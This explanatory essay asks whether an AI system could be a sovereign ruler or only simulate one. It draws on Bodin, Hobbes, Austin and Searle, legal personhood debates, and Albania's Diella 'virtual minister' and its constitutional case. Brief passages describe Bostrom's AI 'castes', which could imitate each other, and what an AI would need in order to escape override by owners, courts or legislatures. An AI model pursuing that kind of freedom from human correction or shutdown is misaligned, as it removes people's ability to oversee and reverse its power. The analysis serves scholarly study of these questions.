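# Can an AI system be a sovereign authority, or only simulate one?

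## What sovereignty is and what it would take for an AI to have it

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a population within a territory. Every holder so far has been a human being or a body of human beings, such as a king, a junta, a ruling party or a whole people acting through a constitution. Political theory had little reason to ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be sovereign, or could only imitate a sovereign, until states and companies began using software to make, guide or enforce decisions about people. This practice is called algorithmic governance. Some writers use the term algocracy for a system in which algorithms structure or make a society's public decisions. One of them, the philosopher John Danaher, argues that such a system can lack legitimacy even when it decides well.

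Whether an AI could be sovereign involves two questions, whether it could hold supreme power and whether it would have any right to it. In ordinary politics, power and right can exist separately. An occupying army can run a city it has no right to govern, and a government in exile can keep its right to govern after losing all control. Evidence about what machines can do helps answer the first question but settles very little about the second.

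### The words of the definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory", and each of the words excludes something.

The entry uses the philosopher R. P. Wolff's definition of authority, "the right to command and correlatively the right to be obeyed". Authority is therefore more than the ability to make people do things, since a mugger has power over his victim but no authority. A sovereign's authority comes from a source that others acknowledge, which in the past might have been hereditary law or a divine mandate and today is nearly always a body of law.

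A police chief and the head of a company have authority, but neither is sovereign, because somebody stands above each of them. A sovereign's authority is supreme, which means that nobody stands above it. Authority can be supreme over some matters and not others. Many member states of the European Union, for example, are sovereign over their own defence but not over their currency or trade policy. The political theorist Alan James objects that sovereignty is either present or absent and cannot exist in part. The encyclopedia's answer is that only the range of matters is limited, and authority within that range is still supreme. On this view, an AI could be sovereign over a currency and nothing else, but only if nobody could take control of the currency back.

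A state has authority over the people living inside its borders, whatever their nation or religion, whereas a wandering tribe's authority moves with the tribe. A company whose software sets rules for its users governs them because they hold accounts, wherever they live, so it would lack this territorial part of sovereignty however strict its rules or numerous its users. Territorial sovereignty also requires other states to accept that they may not interfere inside the borders, and the encyclopedia compares their recognition to a law against trespass.

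### Bodin, Hobbes and Austin

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, published the first extended European treatment of sovereignty in 1576, during a civil war between Catholics and Calvinists. He defined sovereignty as absolute and perpetual power over the members of a commonwealth. Bodin's *The six books of a common-weale*, in the English translation of 1606, describes the sovereign as "hee which commaundeth all others, and can himselfe by none be commanded". Absolute power can override ordinary law, though not the law of God or of nature. "Perpetual" excludes anyone who holds power for a term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* explains that such a person is a trustee, whose power the true sovereign can take away. Bodin's chief mark of a sovereign is the power to give law to everyone without the consent of anybody greater, equal or lesser. The powers to make war and peace, hear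 final appeals, levy taxes, grant pardons and control the coinage all follow from it.

Under his rule about terms and trustees, Bodin denied that the Roman dictator was sovereign, although the dictator had absolute power during his term. By the same reasoning, an AI that received every power of the state from a parliament would be only a lieutenant if the parliament could revoke those powers. Bodin preferred kings, but as Ford noted in *Sovereignty* (1998), both he and Hobbes accepted that a body of people could be sovereign. So an AI is not ruled out just because it can run as thousands of copies. It would be a problem if the copies gave conflicting orders, because Bodin thought that nobody can be a subject where several parties each have the power to make law.

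The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who also wrote during a time of civil war, argued that people create a sovereign by a covenant that transfers their rights to one person or group, whose will then stands for theirs. (How one party's words can come to count as another's needs its own theory, which bears on whether a machine could hold an office.) A promise to obey a conqueror creates a sovereign just as well. The ruler's authority lasts as long as the ruler protects the subjects, and Hobbes recognised no further question of whether an effective sovereign is also rightful.

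John Austin, an English legal theorist, defined sovereignty by observable facts in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). His sovereign is a person, or a definite body of persons, whom most of the population habitually obeys and who does not habitually obey anyone else on earth. The definition does not require the sovereign to be good, and Austin insisted that whether a law exists is a separate question from whether it has merit. This looks like the easiest of the three accounts for an AI to satisfy, because an observer would only have to watch who obeys whom.

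Austin held that a law properly so called exists only where a rational being faces threatened harm for disregarding the desire of another being "of a like nature". On his account, a regular pattern with nobody's wish or threat behind it is a law only metaphorically, as in the laws of physics. If an AI has no wishes, its rules are laws only in that sense, even if everyone follows them. If its rules express the wishes of the people who run it, those people are the lawgivers. An Austinian who argues that an AI can be sovereign must therefore show that it has something like a will, or drop this part of the theory.

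### Where nobody wears the crown

Modern states fit all three theories rather badly. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the people sovereign, ruling through their general will, and the most widely accepted version today is a people ruling through a body of law. Austin's sovereign is hard to find in such a state, because the president obeys the courts, the courts apply statutes, the legislators answer to voters, and the voters obey the law like everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin* recounts that Austin ended up describing the British sovereign as the King, the House of Lords and all the electors of the House of Commons together.

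His defenders can read "sovereign" as the name of an office rather than of whoever holds it. This also solves an old puzzle about succession, because people who have not yet formed a habit of obeying a new ruler already have a habit of obeying the office. The same would apply to a new version of an AI model that replaced an old one overnight. Alternatively, his defenders can say that the sovereign is whoever could act without constraint if they chose to. A large and lasting majority of American voters, for example, could elect legislators to amend the Constitution and officials to appoint judges who would interpret it as the majority liked.

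An AI could not become sovereign in a constitutional state just by holding a powerful office, because the people who can amend the constitution would still have authority over it. To be sovereign, it would have to gain control of the amendment process.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

De facto power is the ability to get decisions carried out, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. Authority is a claimed or actual right to command and be obeyed. Because the claim can be false, there is a middle case in which a body claims the right to rule and enough people go along with the claim for it to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this effective or de facto authority. For example, a usurper's tax office can tell people they are obliged to pay, and most may do so, but that doesn't prove they owe the money.

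Legitimacy has two senses, and arguments about AI government go wrong when they confuse them. In the sociological sense, which comes from Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its people believe that it is. Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in legality. In the normative sense, a regime is legitimate if it has the right to rule. A survey showing that a population trusts an AI more than its ministers would be good evidence of sociological legitimacy but little evidence of normative legitimacy. Some theorists think this split is too sharp. David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which takes more than their happening to approve of it.

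The sociological sense also matters for power. Weber thought that faith in a social order makes behaviour steadier than self-interest or habit does. If he was right, people would obey an AI less reliably if they did so only for convenience than if they took its commands to be binding.

### What an AI system is

AI systems of the kind now in wide use are built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers. Developers train the model by running a program that adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of text and many practice tasks, until the outputs score well. The model does nothing on its own. Other software sends it a request and reads the output. If the output is an instruction to use a tool, such as one that searches a register, runs a program or sends a payment, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Engineers call a system an agent if it works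 through many such steps towards a goal.

An operator can run one copy of the model or many at once, each with its own instructions and records. All of them need chips, electricity and a building, and whoever owns these can stop the copies, retrain the model or replace it. The model also depends on companies other than its owner. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. They add that routine updates can gradually shift a model's behaviour away from what its makers first intended. A human king could also fall to his guards or creditors, but they could not directly alter his judgement the way an owner can alter a model's by retraining it.

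### Tool, adviser, official, sovereign

Taxation illustrates the roles an AI might play in government. As a tool, the AI calculates what a household owes under rules that others write and apply. As an adviser, it recommends which returns to audit or whether to raise the rate, and a human decides. In Book III of his treatise, Bodin wrote that a prince's advisory council should have "no power of action, nor of issuing commands", because a council that gives orders diminishes sovereignty.

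If the AI system is an official with delegated power, it issues the tax demand itself. The demand binds the household unless a court or a minister cancels it, and the legislature can withdraw the system's power at any time. If the AI is sovereign, it decides which taxes exist, and no one has a right to reverse its decision.

A system's place on this scale depends on who can cancel or reverse its decisions, if necessary by switching it off. Skill has little to do with it, since a brilliant adviser is still an adviser and some sovereigns have been incompetent. Cases are harder to classify when the formal role differs from the actual one, as when a minister has the right to reject the system's advice but has not done so in ten years.

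### Two other meanings of "sovereign"

In writing on AI safety, "sovereign" usually has a technical meaning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be long-range. Tools are another caste. Bostrom is concerned with how to control such systems, and he thinks each caste could more or less imitate the others.

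This definition doesn't require subjects, a territory or a right to rule. According to the notes, an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would count as a sovereign, and so would the reader, if the reader were artificial. Conversely, if a state made an oracle's answers binding law, with no appeal and no way to repeal the arrangement, the oracle would still only answer questions and so would not meet the definition, but it would be much closer to political sovereignty than any number of autonomous AI office workers.

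"Sovereign AI", as governments and technology companies use the phrase, means something else again: a nation's control over the AI it depends on. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, break it into data, computing capacity, models and norms, the last covering local languages and values. They score each between 0 and 1 and combine them in a weighted sum,

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

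where the weights add up to 1 and reflect what a government cares about. Control over models gets a boost from the product of data and computing capacity, so a country that has plenty of one and little of the other gains little from the combination. On their reading India has footholds in data, computing and norms and is weaker in models. The index concerns how firmly a state commands its machines. A country that had sovereign AI to perfection would own an AI with no sovereignty whatever.

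### What "only simulates" can mean

Someone who says that an AI could only simulate a ruler may have any of three complaints in mind.

One way an AI can simulate sovereignty is to model a government without governing anybody. Researchers can have copies of a language model play ministers, generals and voters and pass budgets for an invented country, but no real person pays the taxes. A more realistic simulation would still not govern anybody. That would change if people outside the exercise started treating its outputs as orders.

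Another objection is that the AI is a front for officials. A minister might announce that the system has decided, when officials wrote its instructions, threw away the answers they disliked and approved the rest. The power then belongs to the officials, even though the public may obey the system in good faith. One can test for this by checking which takes effect when the system's output differs from what the officials want.

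Or the AI may govern in effect without the standing of a ruler. People do as it decides, but it has no office or title, and perhaps the law does not allow it to have one. Bodin described a human case. In old Scotland, he reported, when the king was a child, the law gave the whole government of the realm to the next of kin, on condition that he did everything in the king's name. Bodin held that the kinsman was not sovereign, since the power he used belonged to someone else.

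This last situation is not clearly a simulation. Bodin would say that an AI in the kinsman's place only exercises someone else's sovereignty. Hobbes, who did not distinguish effective from legitimate authority, gives much less reason to say so. For Austin, the answer would depend almost entirely on whether people habitually obeyed the AI, provided it could meet the requirement of having a will. But all three would dismiss the invented country, and where the AI is a front, they would look for the people giving the orders.

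The table below splits sovereignty into its parts. The tests for an AI should be no harder than those that human rulers have passed. Bodin admitted that a prince depends on the eyes, ears and reports of others, and kings relied on other people to collect taxes and fight off rebellions.

| Part of sovereignty | What an AI system would have to show | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Office | The post of ruler belongs to the system itself, and outlasts a change of model | Standing |
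| Recognition | The population takes its orders as binding, and other states deal with it as the ruler | Sociological legitimacy |
| Final decision | No owner, operator, court or legislature can override it | Power and standing |
| Knowledge | It can find out enough about the population to govern, including what people would rather hide | Power |
| Choice of aims | It settles which of several conflicting aims comes first, instead of receiving the ranking from someone else | Power |
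| Administration | Its general decisions reach individual cases, and somebody or something catches the errors | Power |
| Force | Enough people or machines will act on its orders against those who resist | Power |
| Right to rule | Its subjects have a real duty to obey it, whatever they happen to believe | Normative legitimacy |

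## Whether a machine can hold a public office

An office is a set of powers and duties that outlasts whoever holds it. When a tax inspector retires, her successor can enforce the demands she signed, because she signed them for the state. Holding an office therefore takes more than doing its work, because the holder's words must also count as somebody else's. Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic account of how that happens.

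### Actors, authors and bridges

Chapter 16 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* begins with the word "person", which comes from the Latin for a stage mask. For Hobbes, a person is anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as another's. Someone who speaks for himself is a natural person, while someone who speaks for another, such as an attorney or a deputy, is an artificial person. The same human being can be both, as when a lawyer argues a client's case and then orders her own lunch.

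Hobbes next separates the actor, who speaks, from the author, who owns what the actor says. He takes the idea from property. Just as an owner of goods has a right over them, the author of an action has a right to do it, and Hobbes calls that right authority. Authorisation is licensing an actor to use that right. Suppose a merchant authorises an agent to buy wool at up to ten pounds a sack. If the agent agrees to nine, the merchant owes the money as if he had made the bargain himself. If the agent agrees to twelve, the merchant owes nothing, because he never licensed that price. An agent who only pretended to have a licence must honour the bargain himself.

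Hobbes says that things can have representatives too, "by fiction". A church can have a rector, a hospital a master and a bridge an overseer, who may collect money for its upkeep. The bridge cannot give the overseer authority, because "things inanimate cannot be authors", so the authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge. Ownership depends on law, so nobody can represent a bridge until there is a state. Guardians act for children and the insane in a similar way, except that these people may later recover or acquire the use of reason and accept what the guardian did. Hobbes thought that "an idol is nothing", but pagan gods still held land and goods through officers whom the state appointed.

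A legislature could let an AI system own a building through a human trustee, as pagan gods owned temples. The trustee's authority would come from the legislature, and the system could not have granted it.

On Hobbes's account, an AI can be represented, as a bridge can, but it cannot authorise anyone to act for it. An author needs a right to act, which he can then license to somebody else, and the chapter's only sources of rights for a made thing are its owners and the state. Unlike a bridge, a language model can talk, and Hobbes had little reason to rule out a reasoning engine, since he was a materialist who described life itself as a motion of limbs. But the ability to reason would not give an AI the right that an author needs.

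### Could the machine be the actor?

In government the people are the authors, and the machine would have to act for them. According to Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for it with each member's consent. The members need not agree about anything else, since "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" that makes them one. If the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. An assembly in which every member has a veto is often "mute" and unfit to govern. An AI that ran as many copies would need a rule such as majority voting to settle disagreements among them.

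Hobbes's definition of an actor does not clearly exclude a machine. Most of his actors are human beings or assemblies of them, but he also names the Holy Ghost as a representative of God, and he never argues that an actor must be human. In commercial law, machines already act for people in a weak sense. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) points out that software already concludes trades and negotiates contracts, and the law treats the result as an act of the person who uses it, without first making the software a legal person.

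Hobbes makes an agent who exceeds his authority answer for the bargain he made, and a machine that cannot be an author cannot do that. If an AI official promised a builder a contract that no law allowed it to award, the builder would have a claim against nobody, unless a human being was answerable for the promise. A machine therefore makes a poor minor official on Hobbes's terms, because somebody has to answer when minor officials exceed their limits.

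A machine is less obviously unfit to be sovereign than to hold other public offices. Hobbes's subjects authorise their sovereign without limit, and the sovereign promises them nothing in return, so a machine sovereign could not exceed its authority. A Hobbesian who opposed machine sovereigns would need another argument, perhaps that a machine only simulates the judgement a ruler needs.

### Whether the state is itself a fiction

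Hobbes never made clear which kind of person the state is. *Skinner's Hobbes and the Person of the State* (Shah, 2026) summarises the historian Quentin Skinner's 1999 answer. Skinner called the state a "purely artificial person", in the same class as the bridge, because it can act only through a representative whom others authorise. The people authorise the sovereign, who speaks for the state. The political theorist David Runciman preferred the phrase "person by fiction", and Skinner later adopted his view. Either way, the state is distinct from both the ruler and the ruled, which helps to explain why it still owes its debts after the king dies.

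Their critics reply that nobody can represent a bridge before there is a government, so people cannot have created government by the same kind of representation. They read Hobbes as saying that the sovereign represents the subjects directly, and that "the state" is a name for all those relationships together. A defender of Skinner and Runciman could say that the state is the one exception to the rule about bridges, but Hobbes never wrote that it was. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the text.

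The dispute matters somewhat for a machine ruler. If Runciman is right, the sovereign represents something that was never human, and a machine would only be a new kind of representative in an existing role. If the critics are right, all subjects must be able to acknowledge the ruler's acts as their own, and at least some critics infer that no ruler can do certain things in a subject's name. A machine would have to respect those limits, as a king would. On both readings, the authority comes from human beings.

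Runciman later extended the idea well beyond Hobbes scholarship in *The Handover* (2023), which argues that states and corporations are artificial agents. People built them to decide and act on a scale that no individual could manage, and they outlive everyone who works in them. The title refers to the control that people have given to states and corporations as well as to AI. If Runciman is right, artificial things have ruled people for centuries, and it is hard to dismiss an AI ruler as absurd merely because it is artificial.

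The comparison supports only limited conclusions about AI, because states and companies are made of people. A finance ministry that decides to stop paying pensions needs officials to stop the payments, and some of them may refuse, resign or contact a newspaper. Chesterman makes the related point that companies' decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. An AI that both made and carried out such a decision would be a new kind of artificial agent.

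### What legal personhood would add

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds. Natural persons are human beings, whose status the law recognises. Fictional persons, such as companies, are creations of the law, which can also abolish them. Some countries have given rivers legal personhood, but strictly speaking the person is an organisation of human beings with duties concerning the river, which is very close to Hobbes's overseer and bridge. Alexander and colleagues found that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter.

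A legislature could change this. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its acts would carry a secure digital certificate, so a court could tell which A-corp had acted even if hundreds of copies of several models had contributed. The same device would help with public office, because without something like it nobody could say whether the officeholder was the model, one running copy or the whole installation.

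Legal personhood would not by itself make an AI eligible for public office. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, but they do not serve as cabinet ministers. In Delaware, the American state whose company law many large firms choose, directors must be natural persons, so one company cannot even serve as a director of another. To make an AI a minister, a state would have to change its rules on who may be a minister, whether or not the AI could own property.

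Personhood also does not settle who is held responsible for mistakes. A human minister who takes bribes can lose her post, savings and liberty, but an AI has no liberty to lose and usually no savings. Its builders may not have foreseen what it did. Legal scholars and philosophers write of a "responsibility gap" when the law assigns responsibility for such harm differently from how people think it should.

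Chesterman thinks personhood would widen the gap. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He concludes that most states could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so for now. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that an AI that needs money and computing power to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid losing them, whether or not it can suffer. Its human owners would remain answerable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

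This seems a workable plan for a business. It works less well for a ministry, because fining a ministry takes public money and so punishes the taxpayers. The ministry could instead name a human official who answers for whatever the AI does. But if she has to approve each decision, the AI is only an adviser again, and if she doesn't, she takes the blame for choices she never made.

If immunity from punishment disqualifies a machine from supreme power, it also disqualifies Hobbes's kings. Hobbes held that a subject who complains of injury by the sovereign complains of something he himself authored, so nobody could justly punish a king.

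### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving a machine a ministry, at least in name. The system, Diella, began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with help from Microsoft and technology from OpenAI.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as a member of his new cabinet. He promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. According to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued to the *New York Times* that Albania is a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult, and that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee.

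The legal documents were much more limited. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September 2025 and the Council of Ministers by a second decree on 15 September. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarizes the disputed clauses, which also make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The decrees therefore named Diella but gave the job to Rama, much as Hobbes's overseer is appointed to act for a bridge.

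AKSHI's own plans also fell short of the promise. Its director of AI, Enio Kaso, told the American radio station WBUR in *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that Diella would draft tender terms, propose who was eligible to bid, and estimate a maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data. He said responsibility would always stay with the human who accepted its suggestions.

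Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the clauses down. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, and had given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional conditions for a minister. The party held that only real people can make up a government, and that an algorithm cannot bear criminal responsibility.

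The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Partly on procedural grounds, the judges held that they could not review the clauses in the abstract, because the clauses concerned one named office-holder, the prime minister, and set no general rule. The deputies also lacked standing to complain about the powers of other institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that the president had infringed.

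*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges describing Diella as a program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. They concluded that the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

The Albanian government won its case because the court found that nobody had appointed Diella, the government's virtual minister, to the cabinet. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment nevertheless remains in force. The judges did not have to decide whether Albania could ever create a real AI minister, but they held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the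 constitution and the law give to state bodies. Creating a real AI minister would require openly changing the law, and probably the constitution.

Removing Diella looks easy by comparison. The prime minister is responsible for its operation, so he can presumably alter or retire it. The court added that public bodies must be able to suspend such a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, has already tried to stop it. She says that she licensed them only for the e-Albania assistant. Early in 2026 the administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed her one-million-euro lawsuit to go ahead.

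It is harder to say who is accountable for Diella. Rama told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that he had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to account, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A week earlier, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella, which had neither staff nor a budget after a year in the post. The Constitutional Court ruled that responsibility stays with whichever body or official has the legal power to decide, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). This rule is clear on paper, but it will matter only once Diella has a part in a decision worth contesting.

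By late 2026, Diella, Albania's AI minister, had hardly held a public office in practice. The procurement project was still in development that September. An undated notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets the autumn of the following year as the government's target for bringing AI into procurement. In a video message that November, transcribed in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar reported more than 160,000 officially sealed documents since January 2025 and about 20,000 exchanges a day. Reforming procurement was still a future task. Diella's actual power was limited to guiding people through forms and issuing certificates whose contents were already in the state's registers, which is useful clerical work but involves almost no discretion.

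Prosecutors charged the heads of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, in a case about rigged tenders and links to a criminal group, and the authorities seized assets. *OCCRP* (2026), 24 Orë's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, adds that there were no convictions as of September 2026 and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, the case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument about coffee and cousins, because the people who write the software's instructions and choose its data have cousins even if the software does not.

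### A party leader in Japan and a council in Bulgaria

Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, announced in 2025 that it would make an AI its leader. TRT World reported that the party had no seats in the national legislature and still had to designate a human representative for official filings. Party leader is not a public office. The members could give the AI as much influence as they liked over their own affairs, but it had no power over anyone else. Even if the party had won elections, the AI could not have become prime minister, because Japan's constitution requires the prime minister to be a member of the legislature.

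Bulgaria's minister of innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, set up an informal advisory council made up entirely of AI systems and invited a humanoid robot called Robert to be its first member. The council is to offer analyses, scenarios and questions on long-term subjects such as the labour market and education. It cannot take decisions, and it does not replace the ministry's human experts. The ministry itself contrasted the council with Albania's approach, saying that in Bulgaria the AI advises and does not govern. In practice Diella did not govern either, although unlike Robert it could issue a marriage certificate.

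## Whether a simulated ruler that people obey is a real one

A marriage certificate issued by Diella is valid whether or not the software understands what a marriage is. Many people would still deny that a program could order anyone to pay a tax or go to war, because it might produce the right words but nobody would be there to mean them. The American philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form, and his theory of institutions provides most of what is needed to answer it.

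### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, although he doesn't understand a word of it.

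A computer running a program does what the man in Searle's Chinese room does, only faster. It follows rules for handling symbols by their form. Thoughts have content, meaning they are about something. The man handles the symbols perfectly and still knows no Chinese, so handling them correctly is not enough to supply the content. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough to have thoughts.

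Suppose the papers coming into the room are petitions and dispatches, and the papers going out are decrees. The man could raise the salt tax or invade a neighbouring country without knowing it. On the usual view, to command something is to want it done and to intend the hearer to realise this. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, and to decide is to settle a question in the light of reasons. If the symbols mean nothing to the machine, it can do none of these things. Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Adding detail to the simulation wouldn't change that, and by the same reasoning, making an AI more capable would bring it no closer to ruling.

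Some of Searle's critics answered that the whole system of man, rulebook and characters understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand nothing. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, which Searle thought would only give it more symbols. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but the dispute matters to whether an AI could rule only if ruling requires understanding.

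Chess suggests that simulating an activity can sometimes amount to doing it. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the defeat was real, although hardly anybody thinks Deep Blue knew it was playing. The rules of chess define what counts as a move, so a program that produces legal moves in a real game is playing chess. Simulated rain is not rain, because rain is water. The objection that a simulated ruler is not a real one works only if ruling, like rain, requires something the simulation lacks.

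### Money, presidents and machines

In Searle's own theory of institutions, ruling, like chess, depends on collective acceptance. *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) distinguishes facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as the height of a mountain, from facts that hold only because people collectively accept them. Searle called the second kind institutional facts and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the right printing works (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C), and a person who wins the election and takes the oath counts as the president.

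A screwdriver turns screws because of its shape, but people can buy lunch with a banknote because others treat it as money, and only for as long as they do. In such cases people confer a status, which brings rights and duties. The holder may settle a debt with the banknote, and the creditor has to accept it.

The formula doesn't require X to have a mind. A society could therefore adopt the rule that a certain AI system, running under the seal of the state, counts as its ruler. If enough people went along with the rule, the system would be the ruler in the same sense that the paper is money. Searle later preferred the term "recognition" to "acceptance", because people can go along with an institution they detest.

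Searle's views on machine understanding and on social institutions are consistent. For Searle, whether a machine understands Chinese is a fact about the machine, so a whole country could be wrong to believe that it does, though the country could hardly be wrong in thinking that the paper it uses as money is money. One can therefore say without contradiction that a machine understands nothing and is the head of state.

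Unlike a banknote, however, a president has to do things, such as give orders. Searle's earlier work on language treats an order as an attempt to get the hearer to act, which expresses a wish that the hearer do so. A machine without wishes might therefore hold the office of ruler but be unable to exercise it, like an infant king whose regent gives the orders.

### Whether a command needs a mind

One way around this is to apply the formula a second time. If the system can count as the ruler, a text it issues in the proper form can count as a decree. Traffic lights already work somewhat like this. The lamp does not want anything, but drivers must stop at a red light and can expect a fine if they do not.

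Defenders of the simulation objection have a good answer to the traffic light example. A traffic light conveys the wishes of a legislature and would have no authority without it. The same is true of most software that governments now use. An AI sovereign would have no legislature behind it, so its decrees would not convey anyone's wishes.

But the people who read an AI ruler's decree would still know what the words mean, and they would be the ones treating them as binding. The citizens of ancient Athens filled most public offices by drawing lots. Nobody chose the man whose lot came up, but he held the office because the Athenians had agreed to accept the result. The analogy is imperfect because people had set the options before the lots were drawn, whereas an AI ruler would both write the options and choose among them. Still, it shows that a procedure can settle who must do what without understanding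 the result.

A parliament may pass an act of several hundred pages that no member has read in full, and the members may vote for it for opposite reasons, but courts still apply it. The exact content of a command therefore doesn't have to exist in any single mind. Each member did at least intend to enact something, so a defender of the objection can still hold that lawmaking needs some minds.

A harder case is a general who mutters "open fire" in his sleep. If the gunners obey and then learn that he was asleep, most people would say that he never gave the order. The gunners stop treating his words as an order because their army's rule is that orders come from a general who is awake. So the case doesn't show that every command needs somebody to mean it, though it may seem to. People who knowingly adopted a machine as their ruler would have followed a different rule from the start, and they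 would not later discover anything that disqualified its commands.

The simulation objection is stronger when applied to promises. Suppose an AI ruler offers rebels an amnesty if they surrender. Courts can treat the offer as binding on the state, much as they hold a state to a dead king's debts, so the obligation can exist, but there may be nobody who feels bound by it. Rebels deciding whether to surrender would want to know what stops the ruler from breaking its promise, and the promise itself would give them little assurance. Human rulers have broken amnesties too. The objection gives a reason to distrust an AI ruler's promises, but it doesn't show that the AI isn't a ruler, since rulers can be untrustworthy.

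### States without minds

Another reply to Searle starts from the institutions that already govern people. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, points out that corporations, foundations, states and international organisations all have legal personhood, though none is conscious. Brensing separates moral status, which concerns what people owe to a thing, from legal agency, which concerns whether it can hold rights, bear duties and be liable. Companies have legal agency without moral status, and animals may have only moral status. If that is right, showing that an AI has no inner life does not tell us whether it can have legal powers.

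This argument refutes the claim that only a conscious being can act in law. It is less effective against the claim that some part of the arrangement must be conscious, because conscious people run states and companies. Brensing's scheme also keeps conscious people involved. The AI would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that humans control, and the law could withdraw the AI's standing. An AI in that position would have legal agency but would be far from sovereign.

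Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation* makes the more radical suggestion that the state was a simulation from the start. It cites the opening lines of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which move from clockwork automata, driven "by springs and wheeles", to the state as an artificial man, with officials for joints and an artificial soul that gives it life and motion. Hobbes also thought of reasoning as a kind of calculation. On this reading, he was describing the construction of an artificial intelligence, with a will distinct from that of any member and even from the sovereign's, rather than offering a metaphor or a legal fiction. If governments are themselves artificial minds, it makes little sense to object that an AI only simulates a government.

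The passage roughly supports this reading of Hobbes's machine imagery, but the reading conflates two meanings of "artificial". An artificial lake is a real lake that people made, whereas a simulated lake is not a lake. Hobbes's state is artificial in the first sense, because people made it and it really does tax and punish them, though it still relies on human officials, whom Hobbes calls its joints. As with Runciman's argument, this shows only that an AI's rule is not fake merely because engineers built it.

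### Habit or rule

Much therefore depends on people going along with the ruler, and legal theorists disagree about what kind of compliance is required. John Austin thought habitual obedience was enough. Suppose an AI takes instructions from no one, and for ten years nearly everyone in a country has paid the taxes it set and served in the army when it called them up. That AI has habitual obedience, but it might still fail Austin's further requirement that a command express somebody's wish. This requirement is an older form of the simulation objection.

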